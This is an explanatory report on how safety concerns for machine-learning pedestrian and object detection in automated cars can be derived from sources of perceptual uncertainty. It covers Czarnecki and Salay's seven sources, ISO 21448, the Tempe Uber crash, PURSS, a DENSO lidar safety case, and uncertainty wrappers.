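# Deriving safety concerns for machine-learning perception from the sources of its uncertainty

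## Perception errors, safety concerns and two ways of listing them

An automated car has to work out what is around it before it can decide what to do. Its perception system turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the scene, including lanes, other vehicles and pedestrians. Much of perception now relies on machine learning because nobody can write rules that identify every pedestrian, whatever the clothing or lighting.

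Engineers who have to show that a machine-learning perception component is safe often work from a list of the underlying problems that could make it go wrong, usually called safety concerns. Some lists come from experience, with specialists pooling the problems they have met or read about. Others are compiled by going through a model of how perception works and asking how each part could make the result less certain. It is hard to say whether working from a model misses fewer problems, though it looks more thorough.

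### How a pedestrian detector learns

Before anyone collects data for a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images, the developers need a concept of a pedestrian. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) defines a pedestrian as someone in the road who is neither riding nor sitting in a vehicle. The developers also have to define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car will drive. The ODD can restrict weather, place and time of day, and it can require or exclude particular kinds of road and traffic.

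The developers then record street scenes, which can only be a sample of those that could occur, and human labellers draw a box around each pedestrian in the images. This produces a dataset D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)}, where each x is an image and each y is its set of boxes. Given an image, a neural network with adjustable parameters θ assigns a probability p(y | x; θ) to any set of boxes. Training adjusts θ to make the human labels as probable as possible, by minimising the loss −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ). Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, stress that the network learns only correlations between pixel values and boxes, and nothing about what a person is. It gives wrong results wherever the dataset has left it with a poor approximation of the real relation between images and their contents.

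Next, the developers run the trained detector on labelled images that they kept out of training, and count the missed pedestrians and the false alarms. If the score satisfies them, they install the detector in cars, where it interprets new images with no labeller to correct it. Czarnecki and Salay use the term perceptual uncertainty for the limited knowledge of the true state of the world that remains after perception has given its estimate. A test score helps to estimate this uncertainty, but they point out that the quality and representativeness of the test set also matter. If a detector finds 99 of every 100 pedestrians in images from dry summer afternoons, for example, the developers still know little about how well it will detect them in November rain.

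### Why a component without a fault can be unsafe

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 cars at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They drove each car at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark, and varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes over 167 runs. At 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends at crosswalks, the Mazda CX-5 slowed by an average of 84% for a dummy in plain black, but did not slow at all when the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The Honda CR-V did not slow for the dummy with strips at any level of lighting. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run.

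The Honda and the Mazda did brake for other clothing on the same track, so a broken part is an unlikely explanation. Kidd and Spivey could not establish the cause, but they guess that the strips cut the human outline into segments. They did not examine the software, so the case illustrates a kind of failure without proving anything about machine learning in particular.

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions and assumes that the intended function is itself safe. For systems where this assumption fails, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It covers unreasonable risk from systems that may be free of faults in the ISO 26262 sense. ISO lists a function's inability to perceive the environment correctly among the causes of this risk,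 and adds that such causes matter especially where machine learning is used.

### From a safety concern to a hazard

ISO 21448 describes the chain of causes that leads such a system to behave dangerously. The chain starts with a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in a component that works as built but does not perform well enough for safety. The weakness may be in the specification, which can leave something out, or in technical capability, as when a sensor's range is too short. It causes a wrong output only when some circumstance in operation triggers it. The standard calls this circumstance a triggering condition and the wrong output an output insufficiency. The wrong output may then contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, alone or together with wrong outputs from other components.

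In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and other engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch add a link at the front of the chain. They call it a safety concern and define it as the source of a functional insufficiency in a neural network. Their main example is a car that meets an unfamiliar road sign ordering drivers to stop. They also discuss a stop sign that the network misses because of an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make a network err.

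| Link in the chain | Unfamiliar stop sign | Stop sign and adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | The training data held no similar signs | The network is brittle: small changes to an image can change its output |
| Functional insufficiency | It fails to generalise to signs of this kind | Its detection of signs gives way under certain patterns |
| Triggering condition | Such a sign stands at the roadside | The patch is in the scene |
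| Wrong output | The network does not recognise the sign | The network misses the sign |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not stop | The car does not stop |

An error log would record both cases in much the same way, but their remedies differ. More varied signs in the training data would help with the unfamiliar sign but would probably do little against the patch. For the patch, Abrecht and colleagues mention adversarial training (training on inputs altered to mislead the network) and combining several sensors. This difference in remedies is why they catalogue concerns rather than errors. ISO's examples also include an uncommon road sign, but there the sign is missing from the specification, so a missed sign can result from a gap in the specification as well as in the training data.

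Many wrong outputs do no harm. If the network mistakes the unfamiliar sign for a different sign that also requires a stop, the car still stops. Willers and colleagues describe a car at 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away, an error that very probably does not affect safety. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with a lidar detector, notes that object tracking, sensor fusion and motion planning all lie between a detector and a hazardous behaviour, so a result for the detector alone does not establish that a driving situation is dangerous.

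Willers and colleagues, who introduced safety concerns in this sense, defined the term more broadly than their successors did. They included any underlying issue that may harm safety, either by causing a functional insufficiency or by making safety hard to assess. The opacity of deep networks makes safety hard to assess because engineers cannot explain the errors that occur, even if opacity causes none of them. The broader definition fits practice better because millions of learned parameters are harder to inspect than I-beams and bolts. Abrecht and colleagues keep opacity on their list despite their narrower definition.

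### What a catalogue is for

The most obvious use of a catalogue of safety concerns is to choose countermeasures. One measure may address several concerns. Sensor fusion, for example, helps with both brittleness and detections that flicker from one video frame to the next. Without a list of concerns, it is hard to tell what a measure is supposed to achieve or which concerns it doesn't address.

A catalogue also guides data collection and test planning. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses the case of a pedestrian whom the automated car cannot see. The car cannot predict what the pedestrian will do, and the specification did not mention occluded areas that might contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian's presence in such an area. The analysis leads to a requirement that the dataset contain labelled occluded areas.

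The heaviest use is in the safety argument, or assurance case, a structured set of claims and evidence that an auditor can check. Willers and colleagues hold that releasing a driving system requires an argument that its developers have identified, understood and mitigated *all* safety-related concerns. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, show how part of such an argument might look for a driverless regional train, whose software marks the pixels of a camera image that belong to the track. Inaccurate labels are one of their concerns. One annotator might mark only the metal rails while another marks the entire track structure. They break the concern down into goals, and the goals into requirements that a project either meets or fails. A human inspector must review more than a set percentage of the labels, for instance. Another requirement compares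 two versions of the model, one trained on accurate labels and one on inaccurate labels, and demands that

|PI(accurate) − PI(inaccurate)| ≤ ε,

where PI is a measure of performance on the same accurately labelled test set and ε is a threshold fixed in advance.

Schnitzer and colleagues enter all this in a table that links each concern to requirements and measures. A reader can see from the table when a listed concern has no measure against it, but not when a concern is missing from the list. The method therefore depends heavily on its initial list, and Schnitzer and colleagues call a comprehensive list its foundation. They also acknowledge that even a completed table does not give a probability of harm.

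### What an omission costs

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. With each switch it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. When it finally placed her in the car's path, 1.2 seconds remained, which was too little time to avoid her within the braking limits its designers had set.

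The NTSB attributes this to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The trip was otherwise within the limits that Uber had set. The route was mapped, the road was dry, the speed was permitted, and Uber did not restrict driving at night. Pedestrians did use that stretch of road, which has no sidewalk. The city later counted 66 of them there in a day, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

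The missing case was one of several causes of the crash. The safety operator was streaming a television show on her phone, Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, and the software suppressed braking for one second in emergencies to guard against false alarms. A better list of concerns would have been only one of several safeguards that might have prevented the crash.

Omissions also make test results look better than they should. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the dummies in the institute's standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version, which did not include reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey warn that manufacturers may design too narrowly for the standard dummies.

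### Derived and collected catalogues

A collected catalogue is a list that experts put together from experience, literature and discussion. Willers and colleagues published one with nine concerns, which Abrecht and colleagues reworked into fourteen after discussions among safety experts and feedback from engineers. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend that anyone starting a project take the published lists, remove whatever does not apply, and have a team of AI, safety and domain specialists add what is missing.

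A derived catalogue comes from asking fixed questions about each part of a model of perception. Czarnecki and Salay provide a starting point. They regard perception as a form of measurement and borrow a rule from an international guide to measurement, which requires people to identify and assess the sources of uncertainty in the procedure, the instruments and the particular measurement. They draw the path from the concept of a pedestrian through recorded scenes, labels and training to the car in operation, and mark seven sources of uncertainty along it, F1 to F7. Their position paper covers only the sources and ways of assessing them, so deriving a catalogue also requires asking which concerns each source gives rise to.

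Real catalogues fall between these two extremes. Abrecht and colleagues sort their concerns into four groups by origin and describe the approach as "systematic and comprehensive", though much of the content came from discussion. Derivation also needs people to choose the model, word the questions and decide when two answers amount to the same concern. Someone who has never worked with a badly labelled dataset can ask the right question about labels and still come up with a thin answer. Catalogues differ in how much the structure directs the search and how much the search relies on what participants happen to remember.

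### Two kinds of coverage

Catalogue coverage is the share of the real causes of perception error that a catalogue contains. If R is the set of real causes and C is the set of causes in the catalogue, catalogue coverage is |C ∩ R| / |R|. It is easy to confuse with data coverage, which is the share of the relevant situations that a training or test dataset contains.

Electric scooters show how a gap in data coverage differs from a gap in a catalogue of causes. Nobody foresaw them when many of the detection datasets were built, and Abrecht and colleagues note that a detector trained on such data would generally class the rider as a pedestrian. A catalogue from the same years could still have contained the cause if it had an entry for changes in the world after training. Conversely, a team might film every kind of road user but never consider wrong labels.

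Developers can measure data coverage at least in part. Czarnecki and Salay suggest tagging scenes with features such as occlusion and illumination and counting the tagged scenes, with extensive field testing to find situations that nobody thought to tag. Developers cannot measure catalogue coverage this way because nobody has R. Schnitzer and colleagues face a small version of this problem when they list the conditions their track detector must withstand, including sensor noise, bad weather and dirt on the lens. They concede that they can hardly claim the list is complete, and call for a separate search for unknown conditions. Evidence about catalogue coverage has to come indirectly from comparing catalogues with one another or with errors that turn up later. One would need such evidence to decide whether a team that starts from the sources of uncertainty misses fewer causes than a team that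 starts from what its members already know.

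## The seven sources of uncertainty named by Czarnecki and Salay

Czarnecki and Salay published their seven sources of uncertainty in September 2018, in a seven-page workshop paper where the list takes up about two pages. The paper also presents a small model of perception in which each source has its own place, so a reader can check which parts of the model have a source attached.

### Uncertainty instead of accuracy

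One way to judge a perception system is by its accuracy, or how close its estimate comes to the true state of the world. Engineers who measure lengths and voltages have largely stopped judging measurements this way. Their standard handbook is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* of 1995, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology reissued with minor corrections as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). Czarnecki and Salay explain that the guide allows accuracy only as a qualitative notion, because the true value of a physical quantity is generally unknowable. Engineers can still estimate a measurement's uncertainty, meaning the spread of values they could reasonably attribute to the quantity.

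Correcting a systematic error still leaves uncertainty about the size of the correction. If an engineer finds that a lidar reads 20 cm too long, they can subtract 20 cm from every reading, but the true error may not be exactly 20 cm. The guide's rule about identifying the sources of uncertainty therefore covers systematic effects as well as random ones.

Czarnecki and Salay apply this rule to every perception task, including those that do not measure a quantity. When the task is to classify a person at the roadside as standing or walking, they use a probability for each possible state, because a state is not a number and cannot have a margin of error in the usual sense. The probability expresses how credible that state is given everything the developers know about the perception system. A detector might give "standing" a probability of 0.8 and "walking" 0.2. If it outputs only the most likely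 state, the developers have to work out the uncertainty from other evidence, such as test results.

The analogy does not extend to calculating the total uncertainty. The area of a metal plate is its length times its width, so an engineer can work out how an error in either measurement affects the result. Nobody can write such an equation for a network that detects pedestrians, and Czarnecki and Salay offer no formula for combining their seven sources into a single figure.

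### The perception triangle

Czarnecki and Salay draw perception as a triangle whose corners are situations in the real world, sensory data, and a concept such as "pedestrian". The concept determines what the system has to represent about each pedestrian, including their position, movement and activity. The triangle is loosely inspired by the semiotic triangle, a diagram that relates a word, an idea and a thing.

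The side between the concept and the world is the meaning of the concept, a rule for picking out which people in a street scene are pedestrians. The side between the world and the data is the sensory channel, the path from objects in the scene to the sensors. The third side, between the data and the concept, is interpretation, where an algorithm uses the data to find instances of the concept. Perception has to go from the world through the data to the concept, and identify what the rule would have picked out directly.

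Suppose a pedestrian is standing still in view of a car's camera and radar. The algorithm infers several credible states from the data, such as standing and walking very slowly. The car has access only to these candidates, not to the true state.

Safety requirements also fit into the triangle. The specification of the concept should list whatever could make pedestrians harder to perceive within the ODD, such as poor light, occlusion or unusual clothing. The route from the world to the concept needs a detection range, a limit on uncertainty and a time limit, all of which can vary with the situation. How strict they should be depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. Failing to perceive a slightly rough patch of road makes the ride less comfortable, but failing to perceive a large pothole affects safety.

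### One triangle for development and one for operation

Describing a learned detector requires two of these triangles. The development triangle covers the recording, labelling and training described earlier, in which a limited set of example scenes represents the full meaning of the concept. The operation triangle covers the trained model's use in the car. Czarnecki and Salay assume that the model does not learn further during operation, so it passes from one triangle to the other unchanged.

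Czarnecki and Salay then attach the seven sources to the pair of triangles. Czarnecki shows the same arrangement in a later talk, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, and labels the seventh source "domain shift". Four of the sources need assessment on the road as well as during development.

| Source | Place in the triangles | When to assess it |
|---|---|---|
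| F1 Conceptual uncertainty | The concept | Development |
| F2 Development situation and scenario coverage | The example scenes that stand in for the concept's meaning | Development |
| F3 Situation or scenario uncertainty | The scenes, in both triangles | Development and operation |
| F4 Sensor properties | The sensory channel, in both triangles | Development and operation |
| F5 Labelling uncertainty | The step from recorded data to labels | Development |
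| F6 Model uncertainty | The trained model | Development and operation |
| F7 Operational domain uncertainty | The gap between the two triangles | Development and operation |

### What each source covers and how to measure it

Conceptual uncertainty (F1) arises when people can interpret the definition of a concept differently. Czarnecki and Salay's definition of a pedestrian requires the person to be "within a road", which leaves it unclear whether someone waiting on the kerb counts. The woman killed in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, not riding it, so the definition makes her a pedestrian, but a labeller who had not read the definition closely might well mark her as a cyclist. Experts can review a definition for such gaps, and developers can have several people label the same images and count how often they disagree. A disagreement may come from carelessness rather than a vague definition,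 which is presumably why Czarnecki and Salay also want feedback from the labellers.

Development coverage (F2) is the degree to which the scenes used in training and testing cover the concept and the ODD. Testing is included because if a dataset has no wheelchair users, for example, a detector can't learn from it to find them, and developers can't discover the failure by testing on it. The tags described earlier, for features such as occlusion and illumination, let developers calculate coverage and see what to collect next. But the measured coverage depends on how finely they count. Five levels of occlusion, four of illumination and six kinds of clothing make 120 combinations, and a dataset can include every level of every feature while leaving most combinations empty.

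The third source, situation uncertainty (F3), comes from the scene itself. Sensors receive less information about a pedestrian who is far away or half hidden behind a van, and that information may fit several interpretations. Czarnecki and Salay propose measuring this uncertainty through distance, occlusion, illumination and clutter. In the talk, Czarnecki calls these surrogate measures because they describe what makes a scene hard without measuring the uncertainty directly. He would compare them with the detector's test accuracy and with the uncertainty the network reports to decide whether the development data contain enough hard scenes. His group built a synthetic dataset for such studies because they can vary the rain, clouds or puddles at will in a computer-generated street.

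Sensor properties (F4) include the type of sensor, its range, resolution, noise, calibration and position on the car. Together with the scene, they limit what the system can sense. If a camera has a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall is 36 pixels high in the image at 50 metres, but only 18 at 100 metres. Doubling the resolution would restore the 36 pixels at 100 metres. Distance belongs to F3 and resolution to F4, but the detector receives only their combined effect. Czarnecki and Salay recommend sensitivity studies, which vary a sensor property and observe the effect on the final perception. They want these studies done with the trained model in particular. Using the trained model matters because a sharper camera may not help a network that has learned from blurrier images.

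Labelling uncertainty (F5) covers disagreements and mistakes among the people who label the data. Some come from vague concepts, some from scenes or sensors that leave too little to see, and some from slips. Czarnecki and Salay refer to established methods for measuring and reducing this uncertainty, including combining several labellers' answers. A majority vote works well against slips. If three people each get a label wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. Voting works much less well when the labellers all misread the same definition or cannot see the same hidden pedestrian, because their errors are no longer independent.

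Nobody knows exactly what a network has learned in training or what it will decide in operation, and Czarnecki and Salay call this model uncertainty (F6). It depends on the type and capacity of the model, the training data and the training procedure. They suggest estimating it while the car drives with Bayesian deep learning, which in effect asks many slightly different versions of the network for their predictions. Czarnecki's talk includes a formula for separating the model's part of the uncertainty from the rest. If p is the probability distribution that one version gives, and H is entropy (a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers), the model's part is

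H(average of p) − average of H(p).

Suppose that every version gives a 50% chance that a shape is a pedestrian. Both terms are 1 bit and the difference is 0, so all the uncertainty is attributed to the ambiguity of the image. If half the versions give a 100% chance and the other half give 0%, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is 0, so the difference is 1 bit, which is attributed to the model. The uncertainty in the first case may come from the scene or the sensor (F3 or F4) and in the second from F6, though this goes a little beyond Czarnecki's slides. Developers can follow up uncertain detections by adding training data or changing the type of model, but if the detector misses a pedestrian completely, there may be no detection to follow up.

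Operational domain uncertainty (F7) concerns whether training adequately reflected the scenes and sensors that the car has in operation. For example, a camera may be slightly out of alignment, or calibrated differently from the one that recorded the training images. Unlike F2, which compares the development data with the specification, F7 compares them with what the car meets on the road. The data for a car designed for snow-free roads could cover its ODD perfectly, and the car could still run into an unexpected snowfall. To measure F7, Czarnecki and Salay suggest training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, on the training images without their labels. It should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error marks an input as novel. The measure is how often novel inputs occur on the road. In the later talk, however, Czarnecki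 judged methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to be far from useful in practice.

### How the sources affect one another

Czarnecki and Salay describe several influences among the sources:

- F1 affects F2 and F5
- F3 and F4 affect F5
- F2 affects F6

They also say that F3, F4 and F6 affect perceptual uncertainty on the road. In the example of the person on the kerb, a vague definition leaves the developers unsure whether to collect such scenes (F1 to F2). They collect too few, so the network learns little about them (F2 to F6). When the car meets someone waiting to cross, its perception is less certain than it could have been. The vague definition also leads people to label the few collected scenes inconsistently (F1 to F5).

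Czarnecki and Salay do not describe a link from F5 to F6, so they do not state how bad labels affect the car's behaviour. The link is still a safe inference. They write that model uncertainty depends on the training data, which includes the labels, and training adjusts a network to reproduce those labels, whether right or wrong. A link from F2 to F7 also seems likely, though it too is an inference, because narrower development data leave more situations for the car to meet for the first time.

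In their account of F2, Czarnecki and Salay write that perceptual uncertainty "will be reduced" if relevant situations are missing from the development data or too rare. This should be "increased", since a network with fewer examples has less to learn from. The mistake may come from how F2 is defined, because more coverage is good, while more of most other sources on the list, such as conceptual or labelling uncertainty, is bad. Anyone who uses the list to derive concerns needs to keep this difference in mind and expect one problem to appear under several sources.

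### What the paper leaves open

Czarnecki and Salay call their work a first step. They leave for later research a systematic analysis of how to measure the sources and how much each contributes. They also leave open how to control the sources, build a safety argument on them and derive safety concerns from them.

Czarnecki and Salay do not try to prove that the seven sources are exhaustive. Checking that every corner and side of their triangle diagram has a source would show only that the list covers the diagram, and the diagram leaves things out. It assumes supervised learning from human labels and a model that stays fixed after release. If a company keeps updating its detector with data from its customers' cars, operation feeds back into development, and the diagram has no arrow for that. The sources can also be divided in other ways. For example, Gansch and Adee's *System Theoretic View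 on Uncertainties* derives a taxonomy from lack of knowledge as the root cause.

### Driving with uncertain perception

*PURSS* (2020), a later paper by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, extended Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to address how a car should act when its perception is uncertain. RSS is a set of formal driving rules that guarantees no collisions as long as everyone follows them, but it assumes perfect perception. One of its rules calculates the minimum gap to the car in front from the speeds of both cars, so a wrong estimate of the front car's speed can produce a gap that is too small.

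PURSS replaces each precise estimate with a range of credible values at a chosen level of confidence. In Salay and colleagues' example, the estimated speed of the front car is 30 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, so the range is 29 to 31 m/s at 68% confidence and 28 to 32 m/s at 95%. The rule has to hold for the whole range, including the lowest speed, at which the front car would stop in the shortest distance. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², it needs about 56 metres to stop from 30 m/s but only 49 from 28 m/s. The car behind would therefore have to leave about 7 metres more at 95% confidence than if it used the estimate alone.

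The general rule is that an action counts as safe only if it is safe in every credible state. If S is the set of credible states, then

Safe(S) = the intersection of Safe(s) over all s in S.

If the true state is in S, any action in Safe(S) is safe in reality. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) presents this condition as a criterion for testing perception, and notes that current algorithms output probability distributions that could supply the ranges. Developers can raise the confidence level, but each increase makes the car more cautious, and it may make little progress in traffic. Salay and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

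The rule also allows different requirements for different facts. In his talk, Czarnecki gives sample requirements for a car that may have something in its lane. The car must determine whether the lane is obstructed, and measure the distance to within 5 cm, at an error level of 10⁻⁹ and at all times within the ODD. Whether the obstruction is a vehicle or a fixed object matters less, because the car can stop in either case. For that distinction he allows an error level of 10⁻⁴, for 90% of the time. He concluded that nobody could yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, and saw its use in reducing risk further ahead.

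The seven sources play only a small part in this work. Salay and colleagues cite the earlier paper for the causes of misperception, and give poor labelling and inadequate dataset coverage as examples. PURSS uses the amount of uncertainty that the network outputs, whatever its cause. They note that this requires the network to be calibrated, so that it is right in about 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 90%. The sources still matter because a network trained on consistently wrong labels can assign high probabilities to wrong answers, and it will look well calibrated on a test set with the same mistakes. A developer who adopts PURSS therefore still has to examine the labels and the dataset coverage separately.

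Salay and Czarnecki also contributed to *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021), which describes how to adapt a controller designed for perfect perception to a given amount of uncertainty. In this paper, perceptual uncertainty means the gap between the true value and the perceived one, which is closer to what the 2018 paper would call an error. The method again requires the amount of uncertainty but not its source.

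### The safety case with DENSO

The most detailed later work is a template for a safety argument, developed with the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) aims to connect claims about how often a car crashes with claims about how often its detector makes a mistake, which safety arguments usually leave separate. It starts from a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides that limit among hazards. For each hazard, it multiplies the probabilities that the dangerous situation arises, that a harmful series of perception errors occurs in it, and that a crash follows.

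Their case study concerns a lidar detector and a stopped car ahead. Missing the car in one frame is harmless, because the tracking software keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. From physics and simulation, they calculated that a 0.48-second interruption in braking could be enough to cause a crash. At ten frames a second, this rounds up to five frames, so the detector has to miss the car in at least 14 frames out of a maximum of 55 during the approach.

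They expected more misses in crowded scenes, defined as those with more than ten objects within 40 metres. They tested these scenes separately on KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Margin for sampling error (99% confidence) | 1.5 points | 6.5 points |
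| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper bound on the chance of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but account for almost nine tenths of the combined bound of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. Salay and colleagues observe that crowding dominates the result, but their figures suggest a different reason from the one they expected. The detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in the crowded frames than in the ordinary ones, and the bound is high because there were only 67 crowded frames. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the upper bound on misses would have been about 5.9%, lower than for ordinary scenes. The high bound therefore comes largely from a shortage of data (F2) rather than from the difficulty of the scenes (F3), and the remedy is to collect more crowded scenes before changing the detector.

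The final bound for this hazard is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At ten frames a second, that would allow up to one crash in about 125 hours of driving, so the study shows how to do the calculation but does not establish that the car is safe. Several of its assumptions raise the figure, but treating each miss as independent of the others could make it too low. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which a detector will probably keep missing after it misses them once. They also define the ODD as the conditions in KITTI, clear summer days in a small city. This avoids the question of how well the dataset covers the ODD, but a real project could not choose its driving conditions to match its dataset.

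Salay and colleagues can judge how complete their list of hazards is by using a US typology of pre-crash situations, which accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. The remaining 0.6% could serve as an estimate of what the list misses, if crashes by human drivers are a fair guide. They have no such figure for the conditions that disturb perception, such as rain or crowding. To find those conditions, they suggest CV-HAZOP, which applies guide words to a model of computer vision, and they do not mention the seven sources. Part of the reason is that they were looking for conditions outside the car. Vague concepts and wrong labels would belong in a separate argument about the detector and its data, which they leave to others.

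## Other ways of dividing the sources, and how to choose one

Czarnecki and Salay sort the causes of perception error by the stage at which they arise, from defining a concept to operating a car on the road. Other researchers sort much the same causes by how a developer could measure them, by the kind of ignorance behind them, or by the point at which they enter a statistical analysis. Anyone deriving a catalogue has to choose a division first, and the choice matters because people tend to look for causes under the headings they already have.

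### Three layers around a model

Kläs and Vollmer published a simpler division in 2018, the same year as Czarnecki and Salay. It has three layers, which they draw like an onion. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI*, explains them with the example of a model that recognises traffic signs:

- **Model fit**, the core, covers the errors that the model makes even on good data of the kind its developers had in mind.
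- **Data quality** covers the additional errors that come from poor inputs, such as dark or blurred images.
- **Scope compliance**, the outer layer, is the likelihood that the model is currently working within its intended scope. For a driving system, this scope is the ODD.

Each layer adds uncertainty to the one inside it. Suppose a detector gives a wrong output for 2% of clean images and for 7% of images with a realistic amount of rain, glare and blur. Kläs and Vollmer attribute the difference to data quality, which therefore accounts for 5 percentage points. Suppose also that there is a 95% chance that the car is within the detector's scope. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything that lies outside it, so Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, assume the worst and count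 every output there as a failure. The overall error rate is then at most

0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 1 = 1 − 0.95 × 0.93 = 11.65%.

The outer layer adds up to 4.65 points. It also keeps the bound from falling below 5%, even for a detector that makes no mistakes within its scope.

In Kläs and colleagues' example, a component must recognise stop signs. The probability that it misses one without giving a warning must be below 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. If the car never leaves the intended scope and the component gives no warnings, it may miss at most 148 of 100,000 stop signs in a test. If the car is out of scope 0.05% of the time, the limit for the test drops from 0.002 to about 0.0015, which allows only about 105 misses, over a quarter fewer.

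That chance is also the least certain number in the calculation. Kläs and colleagues note that statistics alone usually cannot estimate it, so developers have to combine records of where their cars have driven with pessimistic estimates from experts. A car can leave its scope by crossing from Germany into France, or without leaving Germany if the traffic signs change. According to Kläs, the German authorities introduced, changed or dropped more than 40 signs in 2017 alone.

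### Using the layers while the car drives

An average error rate of 7% is a poor guide to the risk of error at a particular moment. If it rains a fifth of the time, the 7% could be the average of 3% in dry weather and 23% in rain, and a car programmed with the separate rates could slow down when it rains. Kläs and others have built software for this purpose, called an uncertainty wrapper. It runs outside the model and estimates how likely the current output is to be wrong.

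Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how the wrapper works. One part checks the scope, for example by comparing the car's GPS position with the permitted area. Another part checks for things that lower input quality, such as rain, and uses a decision tree to sort situations into groups with similar error rates. The wrapper then combines the two parts' estimates. The groups have hard edges, so the estimate may jump when, for example, a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on simulated street scenes. All five softened the jumps but were harder to interpret.

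Kläs gives a good reason for handling data quality outside the model. The information that an image has low resolution does not help a network recognise what is in it, so training tends to discard this information, even though it helps predict whether the network is right.

Researchers have used the layers for other tasks too. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends them to cases where a system combines several measurements from one source. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies them to blood samples, but leaves out the scope check because all the samples came from the intended scope. That is reasonable in a study, but it also shows how easy it is to overlook the outer layer, since data collected within the scope contain no examples from outside it.

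The core of the onion is less useful for finding causes. A vague definition of "pedestrian", a thin dataset, careless labelling and a badly chosen network can all contribute to the 2% error on clean images, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which of them did. Kläs and colleagues treat the correctness of test labels as a separate item in their safety argument, which suggests that it does not fit neatly into any of the three layers.

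### Three kinds of ignorance

Gansch and Adee, who work at Bosch, divide uncertainty by what is wrong with the engineers' knowledge. They take from system theory the principle that people can control a system well only if they have a good model of it. A model here is anything engineers use to reason about the system, including equations and diagrams. Uncertainty comes from what the model gets wrong or leaves out.

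They give the example of a universe that contains only two planets. An astronomer could describe it with Newton's laws, treating each planet as a point, and calculate every future position exactly. The astronomer could instead observe the planets many times and record how often each one appears in each region of space, but this model would give only probabilities.

Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains within a chosen probabilistic model. Even if the astronomer knew all the probabilities exactly, they could not use the second model to determine where a planet is at this moment. Under Newton's laws, the same universe has no such uncertainty, so aleatory uncertainty depends partly on which model the modeller chooses.

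Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that the modeller knows about. After a limited number of observations, the recorded probabilities are only approximately right, and each new observation improves them. Similarly, a calculation with Newton's laws that treats the planets as points is slightly off if the planets are really lumpy.

Ontological uncertainty concerns things that the model does not contain. If there is a third planet, its gravity pulls the other two off course, both models fail, and the astronomer has to rebuild them to include it.

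Most earlier work distinguished only aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Gansch and Adee add ontological uncertainty because it needs a different remedy. More observation reduces epistemic uncertainty, whereas ontological uncertainty calls for a broader analysis of the domain and a larger model. They concede that the boundary between these two kinds is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness. A surprising new observation is a sign of ontological uncertainty.

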